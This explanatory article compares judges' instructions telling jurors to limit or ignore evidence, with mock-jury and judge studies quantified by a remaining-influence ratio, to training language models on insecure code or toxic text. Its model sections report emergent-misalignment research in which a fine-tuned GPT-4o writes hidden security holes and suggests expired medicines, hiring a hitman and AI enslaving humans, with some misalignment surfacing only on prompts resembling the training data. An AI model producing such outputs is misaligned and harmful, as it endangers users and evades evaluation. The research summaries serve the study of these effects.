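# Can a learner be made to use information only for a limited purpose?

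## What it means to use information for a limited purpose

Using information for a limited purpose means letting it affect a permitted task but not a forbidden one. Trial judges have long asked jurors to do this with certain kinds of evidence. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, face a similar problem when they choose what text to train a model on.

Suppose a defendant on trial for robbery testifies, and the prosecutor tells the jury that the defendant was convicted of burglary six years earlier. In a US federal court, jurors may use that conviction to decide whether to believe the testimony, but not to infer that someone who broke the law before has probably done it again. Under the Ninth Circuit's *3.6 Impeachment, Prior Conviction of Defendant*, a model instruction for federal criminal trials in the western states, the judge tells jurors to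 consider the conviction "only as it may affect the defendant's believability as a witness". The District of Massachusetts' *2.05 Impeachment of Defendant's Testimony by Prior Conviction* states explicitly that an earlier conviction does not mean that the defendant committed the crime now at issue.

Suppose a software company wants a language model to review code and flag security holes. The model needs examples of insecure code to learn from. One example might copy a file and then set the permissions on the copy so that every user of the computer can read, change and run it. The company wants the model to recognise the line that sets those permissions as dangerous and explain why, but not to write it without warning when a customer asks for a function that copies a file.

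### Limited use, no use and no exposure

Both problems are easily avoided by keeping the information from the learner altogether. A judge can exclude the conviction, and a developer can filter insecure code out of the training data. But then the learner can't use the information for the permitted task either. Jurors must judge the defendant's honesty without a fact that may bear on it. For models, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) measured a loss of this kind in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They further trained OLMo 1B, a small model whose makers had rigorously filtered toxic text out of its data. Training it on only the harmless sentences from a set of Reddit posts made it no better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. Including the toxic sentences made it better at this, but also made it write more toxic text.

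Ignoring information differs from never receiving it, because the learner has the information but may not use it for any task. A juror who ignores the burglary conviction gives it no weight in judging either guilt or honesty. This breaks no rule, but it defeats the prosecutor's purpose in introducing the conviction.

American rule-makers are moving to exclude some evidence that juries may now hear for a limited purpose. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 609, a jury may hear about a testifying defendant's conviction for a crime that did not involve dishonesty only if the judge finds that its value in assessing the defendant's truthfulness outweighs its prejudicial effect. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules, wrote in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that many courts had misapplied this test and let in convictions that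 resembled the crime charged or were otherwise inflammatory. Those are presumably the convictions that most tempt jurors to make the forbidden inference. The committee voted 7 to 2 to require that the value *substantially* outweigh the prejudice, and did not change the separate provision on crimes of dishonesty. The Judicial Conference Standing Committee (2026) approved the change unanimously, and U.S. Courts lists it among the pending amendments for December 1, 2027.

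### Limiting instructions and disregard instructions

Once a conviction is admitted, Federal Rule of Evidence 105 applies. It covers evidence that is admissible against one party or for one purpose, but not against another party or for another purpose. If a party asks in time, the judge must restrict such evidence to its proper scope and tell the jury so. The US Code's *Rule 105* (2012) gives the wording in force since December 2011, and the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) lists no later amendment. A drafters' note links the rule to Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. A judge considering exclusion must ask whether an instruction would be enough.

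Rule 105 calls for a limiting instruction, which tells jurors to use evidence on one question only, such as a witness's credibility and not guilt. An instruction can also limit which defendants the evidence counts against. The Ninth Circuit's *2.12 Evidence for Limited Purpose* describes a case in which a defendant's statements after arrest counted as evidence against her but not, under any theory, against her codefendant. The appeals court held that the trial judge had to give a limiting instruction even though nobody had asked for one. Judges have that duty whenever failing to give the instruction would affect a defendant's "substantial rights".

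A disregard instruction goes further and tells jurors to ignore evidence altogether after they have heard it, typically because a witness has blurted out something inadmissible or the judge has ruled too late to stop an answer. The Ninth Circuit's *6.7 What is Not Evidence* contains both the limited-purpose and the disregard instructions, for the judge to read before the jury retires. The commentary to the Ninth Circuit's *1.4 What is Not Evidence* warns that such general reminders are unlikely to be enough when something damaging has just come out, and that the judge should then speak at once and name the specific statement. The same commentary cites a decision in which an appeals court assumed that the jury had listened and obeyed.

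After a disregard instruction, jurors do best to keep the evidence out of their thinking about the case entirely. After a limiting instruction, however, they have to weigh the evidence on one question and then ignore it on the next, even though both questions may concern the same person and affect the same verdict. In 1932, the appeals judge Learned Hand called this a "mental gymnastic" beyond anybody's powers.

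Many lawyers agree with Hand, but the law professor David Sklansky does not. In his 2013 article *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*, he argues that the sceptics confuse forgetting evidence with not using it. Nobody can forget on command, but judges mostly ask jurors only not to *use* the evidence. Sklansky argues that all of law assumes people can set certain facts aside when they decide. He adds that an instruction doesn't have to work perfectly, since one that removes most of a bias may be good enough for a trial that is imperfect in many other ways. His argument shows that jurors can obey such instructions, but experiments are needed to find out how often they do.

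The US Supreme Court has declined to rely on jury instructions in some situations. In *Jackson v. Denno* (1964), it refused to trust juries to ignore a confession that later turns out to be inadmissible. In *Bruton v. United States* (1968), it refused to trust them to use one defendant's confession against that defendant but not against a codefendant.

### How a language model learns from text

A model in ordinary training gets no instruction from a judge. It gets text and a calculation.

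Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows in the text. The score for this comparison is the loss, a number that training reduces. For a passage of *n* tokens *x₁ … xₙ*, the standard loss is

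L = − Σ log p(*xᵢ* | *x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁*)

where the sum runs over all the tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to each one in view of everything before it. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 10%, that token adds about 2.30 to the loss (using natural logarithms). At 50% it adds 0.69, and at 90% only 0.11.

The model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of adjustable numbers. For each weight, calculus gives the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The training program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

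new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient)

Pretraining repeats this step, called a weight update, over an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the process on an existing model with a smaller, chosen set of examples.

Text can therefore affect a model in two ways. Text in the prompt, which a user or developer supplies when the model is in use, changes the probabilities for that conversation only and leaves the weights unchanged. Text in the training data changes the weights, and that change persists in every later conversation, even if no one mentions the text again.

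The formula also explains why ordinary training on a passage teaches a model both to understand it and to produce it. In the earlier example, code copies a file and opens the copy to everyone. When the dangerous permission setting is the next token, training can lower the loss only by making that setting more probable after similar code, so the model practices writing it. The setting then becomes part of the context for what follows. If a reviewer's comment comes next ("anyone on this machine can now overwrite the file"), the model predicts the comment better when its internal calculations reflect what the setting does, so it also practices understanding the setting. Every token after the first is something to predict and then context for predicting the rest, and both lessons go into the same weights. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the next-token objective as one that "inherently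 entangles" generating and understanding.

The loss does not distinguish examples to follow from examples to avoid. A passage may label bad code as bad, but the model learns to predict the label like the rest of the text. Training treats a misaligned demonstration (a training example that shows a model behaving as its developers do not want) the same as a good one unless the developers change something.

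### The insecure-code experiment

The effect can also spread far beyond the behaviour in the examples. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) first reported this, and *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., 2026) gave a fuller account in *Nature*. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each one, a user asked for help with code, and the reply consisted solely of code with an undisclosed security hole.

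The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding requests, which the original GPT-4o rarely did. The researchers then asked it selected questions unrelated to programming, such as what to do when bored or what to wish for, and it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time. It recommended taking expired medicines, proposed hiring a hitman to deal with a husband, and asserted that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The researchers named this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

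Fine-tuning alone was not the cause, since a model fine-tuned in the same way on secure code did not become misaligned. The effect ranges from almost nothing in weaker models to about 50% in the later GPT-4.1. Its cause is disputed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which draws on more than a million model responses, argues that the misalignment emerges late and comes from training for too long, not from learning the task. Betley and colleagues tracked the process step by step in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. They doubted that stopping early would help, because the model was still improving at the coding task after the misalignment began to appear.

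The experiment shows that a company that wants a code reviewer has more behavior to rule out than it first seemed. The company has to worry about the model writing insecure code and also about the model's advice on medicines and marriages.

### Measuring what gets through a restriction

Jury experiments and model experiments report different things, verdicts in one case and bad answers in the other. A simple ratio puts them on a common scale. Let N be the rate of the forbidden outcome with no exposure to the information, E the rate with unrestricted exposure, and I the rate with exposure under a restriction. Then

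remaining influence = (I − N) / (E − N)

The studies do not report this ratio. It is arithmetic added here, on top of the rates that they do report.

In a mock jury study, participants judge a simulated trial, and the researcher varies the evidence and instructions. In an invented example, 30% of participants vote guilty when they aren't told about the old conviction, 60% when they are told about it without any instruction, and 50% when they are told about it with a limiting instruction. The remaining influence is (50 − 30) / (60 − 30), or about 0.67, so two thirds of the conviction's effect remains despite the instruction. The table shows other results that the same invented study could have had.

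| N | E | I | Remaining influence | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 30% | 0 | The restriction removed the whole effect |
| 30% | 60% | 50% | 0.67 | Two thirds of the effect survived |
| 30% | 60% | 70% | 1.33 | Backfire: the restriction made the effect stronger |
| 30% | 60% | 20% | −0.33 | Overcorrection: the outcome fell below the no-exposure rate |

The ratio needs all three conditions. A study that compares only instructed and uninstructed jurors can show that the instruction had an effect, but without N it can't show how much of the information's influence remained. The insecure-code experiment provides N (0%) and E (20%) for GPT-4o, and a test of any proposed remedy then has to measure I. The ratio is also unstable when E and N are close. If N is 30% and E is 33%, moving I from 31% to 35% changes the ratio from 0.33 to 1.67, and in a small study a four-point difference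 may be due to chance.

Limiting instructions further complicate measurement because the permitted use can itself change the verdict. A juror who properly concludes that a convicted burglar is a less believable witness may vote guilty for that reason alone. If perfectly obedient jurors in the invented study would convict 40% of the time, the remaining influence would be 0.33 even with perfect obedience. Researchers studying prior convictions therefore have to ask jurors about believability as well as guilt. Disregard instructions don't have this problem because they permit no use of the information.

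The same model can have a remaining influence near 0 on one test and well above 0 on another, depending on which questions the researchers ask. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that a model can pass the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. This happened with a version of the insecure-code data in which the user asks for the code for educational purposes.

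The permitted use must be scored separately, because a learner can have a low remaining influence simply by learning nothing. To measure production, Wang and colleagues gave each model 2,000 prompts and had an automatic rater grade the toxicity of what it wrote. To measure recognition, they tested how well a simple classifier could pick out toxic comments using only the model's internal activity. The model with no exposure to the toxic posts wrote the least toxic text but was the worst at recognising toxicity.

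## Telling jurors to ignore evidence they have heard

When jurors hear inadmissible evidence, the judge can tell them to disregard it or declare a mistrial, which means starting again with new jurors. Judges usually give the instruction, and American appeals courts presume that jurors follow it. Psychologists have tested that presumption since the 1950s by staging trials for mock jurors.

### One trial in three versions

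The standard experiment randomly assigns participants to one of three versions of the same trial, one for each rate in the formula for remaining influence. One group never hears the contested evidence (N), a second hears it and may use it (E), and a third hears it, but the judge then rules it inadmissible and tells them to ignore it (I). Because assignment is random, differences in verdicts that are too large to be due to chance must come from the evidence or the ruling.

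Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers ran an experiment of this kind in 1997, described in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005). College students read a summary of a weak case against a man charged with murdering his estranged wife and a male neighbour. Some also learned of a recorded phone call in which the man incriminated himself to a friend. Only 24% of the students who didn't know about the call found him guilty, compared with 79% of those who were free to use it. The judge told a third group to ignore the recording because it was made without a warrant, and 55% of them found him guilty. The remaining influence is (55 − 24) / (79 − 24), or 0.56, so the instruction removed a little under half of the recording's effect.

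Kassin and Sommers added a fourth group, whose judge excluded the recording because it was too hard to make out. In that group 24% voted guilty, the same share as among jurors who never knew about the call. Jurors can evidently ignore some evidence completely, at least when they have reason to think it worthless.

Jonathan Golding and Jerry Hauselt used the same design outside the courtroom in 1994. A stooge in a supposed creativity study told some students unpleasant things about the teaching assistant. Students who heard no gossip rated the assistant's niceness at 9.33 out of 10, and those who heard it gave a 6.58. When the stooge then asked students to forget the gossip because it had been wrong to pass it on, the rating was 6.71, a remaining influence of 0.95 (95% of the original drop). When the stooge retracted the gossip fully, saying that the stories were about somebody else, the rating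 was 8.09, a remaining influence of 0.45.

### The early experiments

In the first well-known courtroom result, telling jurors to ignore evidence increased its effect. In 1959 Dale Broeder reported an experiment from the University of Chicago Jury Project in which adults eligible for jury service listened to a recorded trial about a car accident. Of the 30 juries, 28 found for the injured passenger. Juries awarded an average of $33,000 when they heard that the driver had no insurance, $37,000 when they heard that the driver was insured, and $46,000 when the judge also told them to disregard the insurance. Broeder blamed the "fuss" the court had made over the insurance.

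That works out at a remaining influence of 3.25, but the figure isn't very reliable because it comes from dividing by a gap of only $4,000. If the thirty juries were split evenly, a single jury that awarded an extra $40,000 would have moved its group's average by that much. Another problem is that the comparison group heard that the driver had no insurance, rather than nothing about insurance.

In 1973 Stanley Sue, Ronald Smith and Cathy Caldwell tested how an incriminating tape recording affected jurors in a weak case and in a strong one. In the weak case the recording biased jurors, and the judge's instruction to disregard it did not work. In the strong case the recording made no difference to the verdict, whatever the judge did, presumably because the jurors were already convinced. An instruction therefore matters most in close cases, and experimenters usually write close cases on purpose.

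Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan (1981), in *Inadmissible evidence and juror verdicts*, looked at whether it matters which side the evidence helps. They showed 288 mock jurors videotapes of a realistic simulated trial, varying the evidence and the judge's instructions, and collected individual verdicts before deliberation and group verdicts afterwards. Later scholars summarise the results differently. According to Sklansky, jurors obeyed instructions to disregard evidence for the prosecution, but not instructions to disregard evidence for the defence. Wistrich and colleagues list the experiment among those in which the instructions had no effect in either direction.

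Both accounts could be right if the prosecution's evidence had little influence on jurors anyway. Jurors who would never have used a piece of evidence look obedient when the judge tells them to ignore it. Jurors who have heard defence evidence that raises a reasonable doubt may be unwilling to convict whatever the judge says, though this is a guess about their motives.

In an experiment at the London School of Economics in the same period, W. R. Cornish and A. P. Sealy found that hearing about a defendant's previous conviction made mock jurors more likely to convict, but only if the earlier offence was similar to the one on trial. Telling jurors to disregard the conviction removed the effect entirely, in both a theft case and a rape case. Sklansky found that later researchers repeatedly misreported this result. Some wrote that the instruction had worked only in the rape case, others that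 it had helped slightly, and others that it hadn't helped at all.

### Pooling the studies

In 2013 Sklansky listed 33 published experiments on evidentiary instructions, about two thirds of them on instructions to disregard. Sometimes jurors obeyed, sometimes they didn't, and sometimes the instruction backfired. Researchers had replicated almost none of the specific results. One unpublished attempt to repeat the findings of Sue and his colleagues failed.

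The main meta-analysis, *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006), statistically combines 175 hypothesis tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts towards the side it favoured, and telling jurors to ignore it did not eliminate the shift, whether it favoured the defence or the prosecution. Steblay and colleagues called the remaining effect small but "quite robust".

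"Small" describes the gap between instructed jurors and jurors who never heard the evidence, which is I − N. It doesn't measure what share of the original effect the instruction removed. Suppose a piece of evidence raises guilty votes from 50% to 58%, and an instruction brings them down to 57%. The surviving effect is only seven points, but the instruction has removed just one of the original eight, so the remaining influence is 0.88. This is partly why people on opposite sides can cite the same meta-analysis. Sklansky reads it as proof that instructions reduce the harm. Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024), in *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, cite it in support of studies that found little or no success in eliminating the bias.

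Steblay and colleagues also found that when a judge overrules an objection and admits the contested evidence, the ruling accentuates that evidence, which then has a significant impact on verdicts. This affects the ratio because the 79% in Kassin and Sommers' experiment came from jurors who had heard the judge overrule an objection. If, say, only 70% would have convicted without hearing the objection and ruling, the remaining influence of the excluded recording would be 0.67, not 0.56. Experiments that measure E in this way may make the instruction look more effective than it is.

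The remaining effect of evidence that favoured the prosecution was larger when the judge gave no reason for the ruling or said the evidence had been obtained illegally, and smaller when the judge explained that it was unreliable, hearsay or irrelevant. The effect was also smaller when the judge repeated at the end of the trial that jurors must disregard anything ruled inadmissible. Most of these comparisons are between studies that also differed in other ways, so they are weaker evidence than a single experiment that varies only one thing.

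The nature of the evidence also matters. In two experiments, Pickel, Karam and Warner (2009) found that jurors ignored inadmissible evidence if it was neutral. If it was unusual, their judgments leaned more towards conviction than those of jurors who had never heard it.

### A large recent experiment

Engel and colleagues compared ways of helping jurors ignore a defendant's criminal record. They recruited 1,432 Americans online in five waves and preregistered each wave, recording their plans before collecting the data. Participants listened to about five minutes of evidence on the theft of $5,200 from an employer's safe, with six items pointing towards guilt and six away from it.

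The plan was hard to carry out because the criminal record had no significant effect to remove. The researchers tried having a coworker mention an attempted break-in, having a police officer list three convictions, and describing a previous theft on the same premises. None of these made participants significantly more likely to convict.

The effect appeared when they switched to an unauthorised wiretap on which the defendant admitted taking the money. The reported odds convert to guilty rates of about 56.1% for participants who heard no contested evidence, 94.1% for those who heard the wiretap, and 82.3% for those who heard it but were told by the judge to disregard it. The remaining influence is 0.69. Three more elaborate interventions also failed to remove the whole effect.

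The groups in this comparison came from different waves of participants. Those who heard no contested evidence were in the first wave, those who heard the wiretap were in the fourth, and those who heard the instruction were in the fifth. The researchers randomly assigned people to versions within each wave but not across waves, and they recruited the later two waves by political affiliation. This makes the 0.69 less certain than the wiretap's own effect. That effect is not in much doubt, because the researchers also tested it within the fourth wave, using a version of the case with an added arson charge, and found a similar jump, from about 53% to 95%.

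The table gathers the results for which all three figures are available.

| Experiment | Information to ignore | N | E | I | Remaining influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broeder | Driver's insurance (average award) | $33,000 | $37,000 | $46,000 | 3.25 |
| Golding and Hauselt | Gossip, "shouldn't have told you" (niceness) | 9.33 | 6.58 | 6.71 | 0.95 |
| Golding and Hauselt | Gossip, wrong person (niceness) | 9.33 | 6.58 | 8.09 | 0.45 |
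| Kassin and Sommers | Recording made without a warrant (guilty votes) | 24% | 79% | 55% | 0.56 |
| Kassin and Sommers | Inaudible recording (guilty votes) | 24% | 79% | 24% | 0 |
| Engel and colleagues | Wiretapped admission (guilty votes) | 56.1% | 94.1% | 82.3% | 0.69 |

The newest experiments add to this design. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (2025) reports an experiment with a murder trial that used the three standard groups and a fourth that received a package of extra help along with the judge's instruction. Jurors in the fourth group convicted less often than those who received only the instruction.

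### Which information judges could ignore

Judges, like jurors, often have to ignore evidence they have seen. In a trial without a jury, the judge who rules evidence inadmissible also decides the case. Many courts and commentators assume that training and experience make judges better than jurors at ignoring such evidence.

Wistrich and colleagues tested the assumption on 265 sitting judges at five judicial conferences. The judges decided cases from short descriptions. About half read a version without the inadmissible information, and the others read the same case with it. In most of the scenarios, the second group first had to rule on whether the information was admissible, so any judge who excluded it was supposed to follow their own ruling and ignore it.

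In one scenario, a teacher had lost an arm when a delivery company's truck hit him, and the company disputed only the amount of damages. Some judges learned how much the teacher's lawyer had demanded in failed settlement talks and were reminded that such talks are inadmissible. A demand of $175,000 cut the average award by more than half, and a demand of $10 million nearly tripled it.

| Inadmissible information | What the judges decided | Without the information | With the information excluded |
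|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement demand of $175,000 | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Settlement demand of $10 million | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Plaintiff's admission to a lawyer that there was no deal | Ruled for the plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% |
| Sexual history of the woman in a rape case | Convicted | 49.1% | 20.0% |
| Plaintiff's old fraud conviction | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
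| Facts that prosecutors had promised not to use | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| What a police search turned up | Found the search justified | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| Confession after the suspect asked for a lawyer | Convicted | 17.7% | 20.7% |

The judges failed to set aside the settlement demands, the privileged conversation, the sexual history and the facts covered by the prosecutors' promise. The effect of the old fraud conviction was in the same direction but only marginally significant. In the last two scenarios, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

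We can estimate the remaining influence for two of the scenarios, because some judges ruled the information admissible and their decisions give a rough E. Of the 12 judges who ordered the privileged tape to be handed over, 25% found for the plaintiff, which gives a ratio of 0.86. Of the 13 who admitted the sexual history, 7.7% convicted, which gives a ratio of 0.70. Excluding the information seems to have made little difference to how these judges used it. But the groups are tiny, and the judges who admitted the evidence chose to admit it, probably because they thought it mattered more.

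The two successes should also be interpreted with caution. With about 47 judges in each group of the search scenario, the experiment had an 87% chance of detecting a true difference of 30 percentage points but only about a 20% chance of detecting one of 10 points. It therefore rules out an effect as large as the one in the rape case, but not a much smaller one.

In the confession case, the suspect had written out details of a robbery that police had not given him. Of the 54 judges who read the confession, 53 excluded it, and they then convicted at almost the same rate as judges who had never read it. In a 1997 experiment by Kassin and Holly Sukel, mock jurors whom a judge told to disregard a coerced confession still convicted more often than mock jurors who had not seen one.

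It is unclear why judges could ignore this but not a settlement demand. Wistrich and colleagues doubt that judges simply take constitutional rights more seriously than other rules. They tentatively suggest that judges are more careful with decisions that a higher court is likely to review, such as a conviction or a finding that a search was legal. Sympathy for criminal defendants can't be the whole explanation, because the broken promise also hurt a criminal defendant and the judges still lengthened the sentence.

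Perhaps the judges could also have ignored more than they did but preferred the result they thought just. Wistrich and colleagues concede this possibility for cases like the rape trial. It makes little sense for the settlement demands, since it is hard to see why a judge would think it just to give an injured man less because his lawyer had asked for less.

### Do mock trials exaggerate the problem?

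Lawyers often distrust mock-jury research because the verdicts have no real consequences. Sklansky doesn't accept this objection, even though it would help his argument. He reports that researchers comparing mock and real jurors have repeatedly failed to find major, consistent differences in how they decide. Those comparisons concern decision-making in general, however, so real stakes might still affect how jurors treat a particular instruction. They could make jurors more or less likely to follow it, since a juror with a real defendant has more reason to obey the judge but also more reason to worry about freeing someone guilty.

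A little evidence comes from real juries. Shari Diamond and her colleagues studied videotaped deliberations from 50 civil trials in Arizona. Some judges had told jurors to disregard evidence about insurance or limit their use of it, and these instructions seemed to work only partly. But jurors also speculated about insurance in trials where no one had mentioned it. A mock trial whose comparison group never hears the evidence may miss this speculation.

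The objection that studies relied on students is weaker. Broeder's participants were adults eligible for jury service, and those in the experiment by Engel and colleagues had an average age of almost 40. In 1994, Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos compared judges with adults eligible for jury service. Inadmissible evidence that a defendant had made safety improvements after an accident influenced both groups to a similar degree. If judges are about as susceptible as the public, there is little reason to think that the problem is confined to undergraduates.

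A much better objection is that most of these experiments leave out deliberation. They ask individuals for a verdict, whereas real jurors have to defend their reasoning to about eleven other people. In 1994 Jeffrey Kerwin and David Shaffer found that an instruction to disregard police testimony seemed wholly effective for jurors who deliberated and only partly effective for those who didn't. In 2000 Kamala London and Narina Nunez found that a significant percentage of jurors who had heard inadmissible evidence switched from guilty to not guilty during deliberation. Other researchers have heard mock jurors remind each other to ignore the excluded evidence.

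Steblay and colleagues had only four tests of verdicts reached after deliberation, though, and these suggest only that deliberation may help. In an older Canadian experiment on a limiting instruction, Valerie Hans and Anthony Doob found that deliberation strengthened the influence of a criminal record. So it is reasonable to expect real juries to do somewhat better than the individual jurors in the table, but nobody can say by how much.

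Kerwin and Shaffer also found that the instruction changed deliberating jurors' verdicts but not their private beliefs. A juror can believe that a defendant did it and still vote to acquit because the admissible evidence isn't enough, as the law requires. Researchers who ask "Do you believe he is guilty?" wrongly count that juror as having disobeyed the instruction.

Sklansky also criticizes the design of these experiments. Some compare instructed jurors only with jurors who never heard the evidence. He likens this to testing a drug by comparing patients who take it with people who were never ill, which can show whether the drug is a perfect cure but not whether it helps. Other experiments use instructions that give jurors little reason to obey. In one well-known backfire experiment, the judge excluded a police officer's testimony on the ground that a stakeout "did not legally extend" to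 what the officer saw, an explanation jurors might reasonably have found unclear.

He also points out that researchers treat the lack of a statistically significant difference as proof that an instruction did nothing, when the experiment may have been too small to detect the benefit. This criticism is fair, but it applies equally to the results he likes. When instructed jurors don't differ significantly from jurors who never heard the evidence, the experiment may have been too small to detect any harm that remained.

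His argument about publication bias is more speculative. He argues that psychologists in this field tend to see themselves as correcting the law's naive assumptions, so they are more likely to write up and publish results showing that instructions fail. The confused history of the London experiment gives this some support. Steblay and colleagues included unpublished work and calculated how many missing null results it would take to overturn their findings. The numbers were large enough to suggest that the effects are real but, as Sklansky notes, the calculation doesn't measure how much selective publication has distorted their size.

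### Working imperfectly and working well enough

Sklansky concludes that instructions to disregard evidence work imperfectly, and better in some conditions than in others. The figures support the claim that they have at least some effect. Apart from Broeder's unreliable result, every ratio in the first table is below 1, and both wiretap experiments found a clear benefit from the instruction. People who call such instructions an empty ritual are wrong about those cases.

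But he also describes the average effect that survives an instruction as modest. That average includes evidence that hardly moves jurors, and the effect can be much larger when the evidence is as damaging as a recorded admission. In Kassin and Sommers' experiment, instructed jurors who heard such a recording convicted 31 percentage points more often than jurors who never heard it, when the judge cited the missing warrant. In the experiment by Engel and colleagues, the gap was about 26 points. Deliberation might shrink those gaps, but unless it shrinks them a great deal, a defendant in a close case is much worse off if the jury has heard the recording.

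Sklansky's comparison with the other imperfections of jury trials doesn't settle whether such a gap is tolerable, because no one has quantified those imperfections. An appeals court reviewing such a conviction may have to ask whether there is a reasonable probability that the trial would have ended differently without the error. Edwards (2026), who founded a non-profit that researches fair trials, argues that courts cannot measure how much inadmissible evidence raised the chance of a guilty verdict.

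Whether partial success is enough also depends on why the law excludes the evidence. Some rules are meant to make verdicts accurate, and jurors seem readiest to ignore evidence they can see is unreliable, as they did with the inaudible recording. Other rules exclude evidence that may be accurate, in order to discourage misconduct such as recording people without a warrant. Sklansky argues that such a rule can still deter misconduct if the instruction greatly reduces the evidence's value. An instruction that leaves 0.56 or 0.69 of the recording's influence doesn't do that, since the prosecution keeps more than half of what it gained. Courts usually avoid the problem by suppressing illegally obtained evidence before trial, so the jury never hears it.

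## Telling jurors to use evidence on one question only

Jurors have to keep a robbery defendant's old burglary conviction in mind when they judge his testimony, but ignore it on every other question. This differs from evidence that they must disregard altogether.

The permitted inference and the forbidden one start from the same fact:

- **Permitted:** he broke a serious law, so he may be willing to lie under oath, so his claim that he was at home that night deserves less weight.
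- **Forbidden:** he stole before, so he is a thief by nature, so he probably committed this robbery.

Both inferences involve a judgment about his character, and both make a guilty verdict more likely. They differ in where the conviction enters the reasoning, which a simple formula can show:

case for guilt = other evidence of guilt − (weight × defendant's testimony)

A juror who follows the instruction may use the conviction to give the defendant's testimony less weight, but may not add it to the other evidence of guilt. If jurors hardly believe the defendant to begin with, the conviction can't lower that weight much further.

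### Varying the old crime

Jurors may convict a defendant with a record because the record makes them doubt his testimony, which the judge allows, or because they treat it as evidence that he committed the crime, which the judge forbids. Wissler and Saks (1985), in *On the Inefficacy of Limiting Instructions*, tried to separate the two explanations by varying the crime in the record. A conviction for perjury (lying under oath) should hurt the defendant most if jurors use the record to judge his honesty, while a conviction for the same type of crime as the current charge should hurt him most if they use it to infer that he did it again.

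The researchers approached 160 adults around Boston, in places such as laundromats, supermarkets and airports. Each person read a two-page summary of either a car theft trial or a murder trial, written so that guilt was uncertain. A quarter read a summary that didn't mention a criminal record. The rest read that the defendant had a previous conviction for the same crime, a different crime or perjury, along with an instruction to use it only to judge whether his testimony was believable. The different crime was murder in the car theft trial and car theft in the murder trial. Twenty people read each of the eight versions, then gave a verdict and rated the credibility of every witness from 0 to 10.

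| Defendant's record | Credibility, car theft trial | Credibility, murder trial | Guilty votes, car theft trial | Guilty votes, murder trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 4.45 | 2.95 | 35% | 50% |
| Same crime | 3.40 | 2.90 | 80% | 70% |
| Different crime | 3.20 | 4.20 | 70% | 35% |
| Perjury | 3.25 | 2.65 | 70% | 50% |

Jurors were supposed to use the defendant's record only to judge credibility, but they used it to decide guilt instead. Credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the four kinds of record, even for a defendant convicted of perjury. Across the two trials, guilty votes rose from 42.5% with no record to 60% with a perjury conviction and 75% with a conviction for the same crime.

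Wissler and Saks think the defendant's ratings had little room to fall. Readers gave the other witnesses about 7.4 on average and the defendant about 3.4, presumably because any defendant has an obvious reason to lie. If so, telling jurors about the defendant's earlier conviction barely helps the prosecution on the only question jurors may use it to answer.

The credibility result is less certain than the verdict result. In the car theft trial, the average credibility rating fell from 4.45 without a record to about 3.3 with one. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a real loss of credibility. But a record for perjury lowered the rating no more than a record for murder did, which is hard to reconcile with the legal theory. And when Wissler and Saks adjusted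 for credibility, the record still affected verdicts in the car theft trial.

It did not in the murder trial, after the same adjustment. There, readers who learned of a car theft conviction voted guilty less often than those who knew of no record. The difference is only three people out of twenty and may be due to chance. Wissler and Saks suggest that jurors may resent a prosecutor who brings up a minor crime in a serious case, an idea they take from Cornish and Sealy's London experiment.

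More than half of the readers who knew of a criminal record said that it had made the defendant's guilt more likely. They may have disobeyed the judge, but a juror who only disbelieved the testimony because of the record, as the judge allowed, could truthfully have said the same.

Everyone who learned of a record also received the instruction, so there is no E and the remaining influence can't be calculated. The experiment shows that jurors misused the record despite the instruction, but not whether they would have misused it more without one. Anthony Doob and Hershi Kirshenbaum had made that comparison in Canada in 1972 and found that mock jurors were equally likely to convict with or without the instruction. In Hans and Doob's later Canadian experiment, recordings of the deliberations showed that groups who knew of the record spent no more time discussing the defendant's credibility than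 groups who didn't.

### Inferring a criminal tendency

In 1995 Edith Greene and Mary Dodge looked more closely at what jurors infer from a defendant's criminal record. They mailed a summary of a real bank robbery trial to 105 people whom a Colorado county had recently called for jury service. Some read that the defendant had a previous conviction, some read that a jury had acquitted him of an earlier charge, and some read nothing about his past. Within each group, some also read an instruction limiting how they could use the information.

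*The Devastating Impact of Prior Crimes Evidence and Other Myths* (Laudan and Allen, 2011) reports that evidence of a defendant's prior conviction raised guilty votes from 17% to 40%. Mock jurors were also more likely to convict after reading about a prior conviction than about a prior acquittal, so an accusation alone evidently did less damage than proof of a crime.

Greene and Dodge found that the conviction made jurors see the defendant as more inclined to crime, and that this belief statistically accounted for the extra guilty votes. This is the inference jurors are forbidden to make. The evidence isn't conclusive, because participants gave their verdicts and their opinions of the defendant in the same questionnaire. Some may have called him dangerous because they had already decided that he was guilty.

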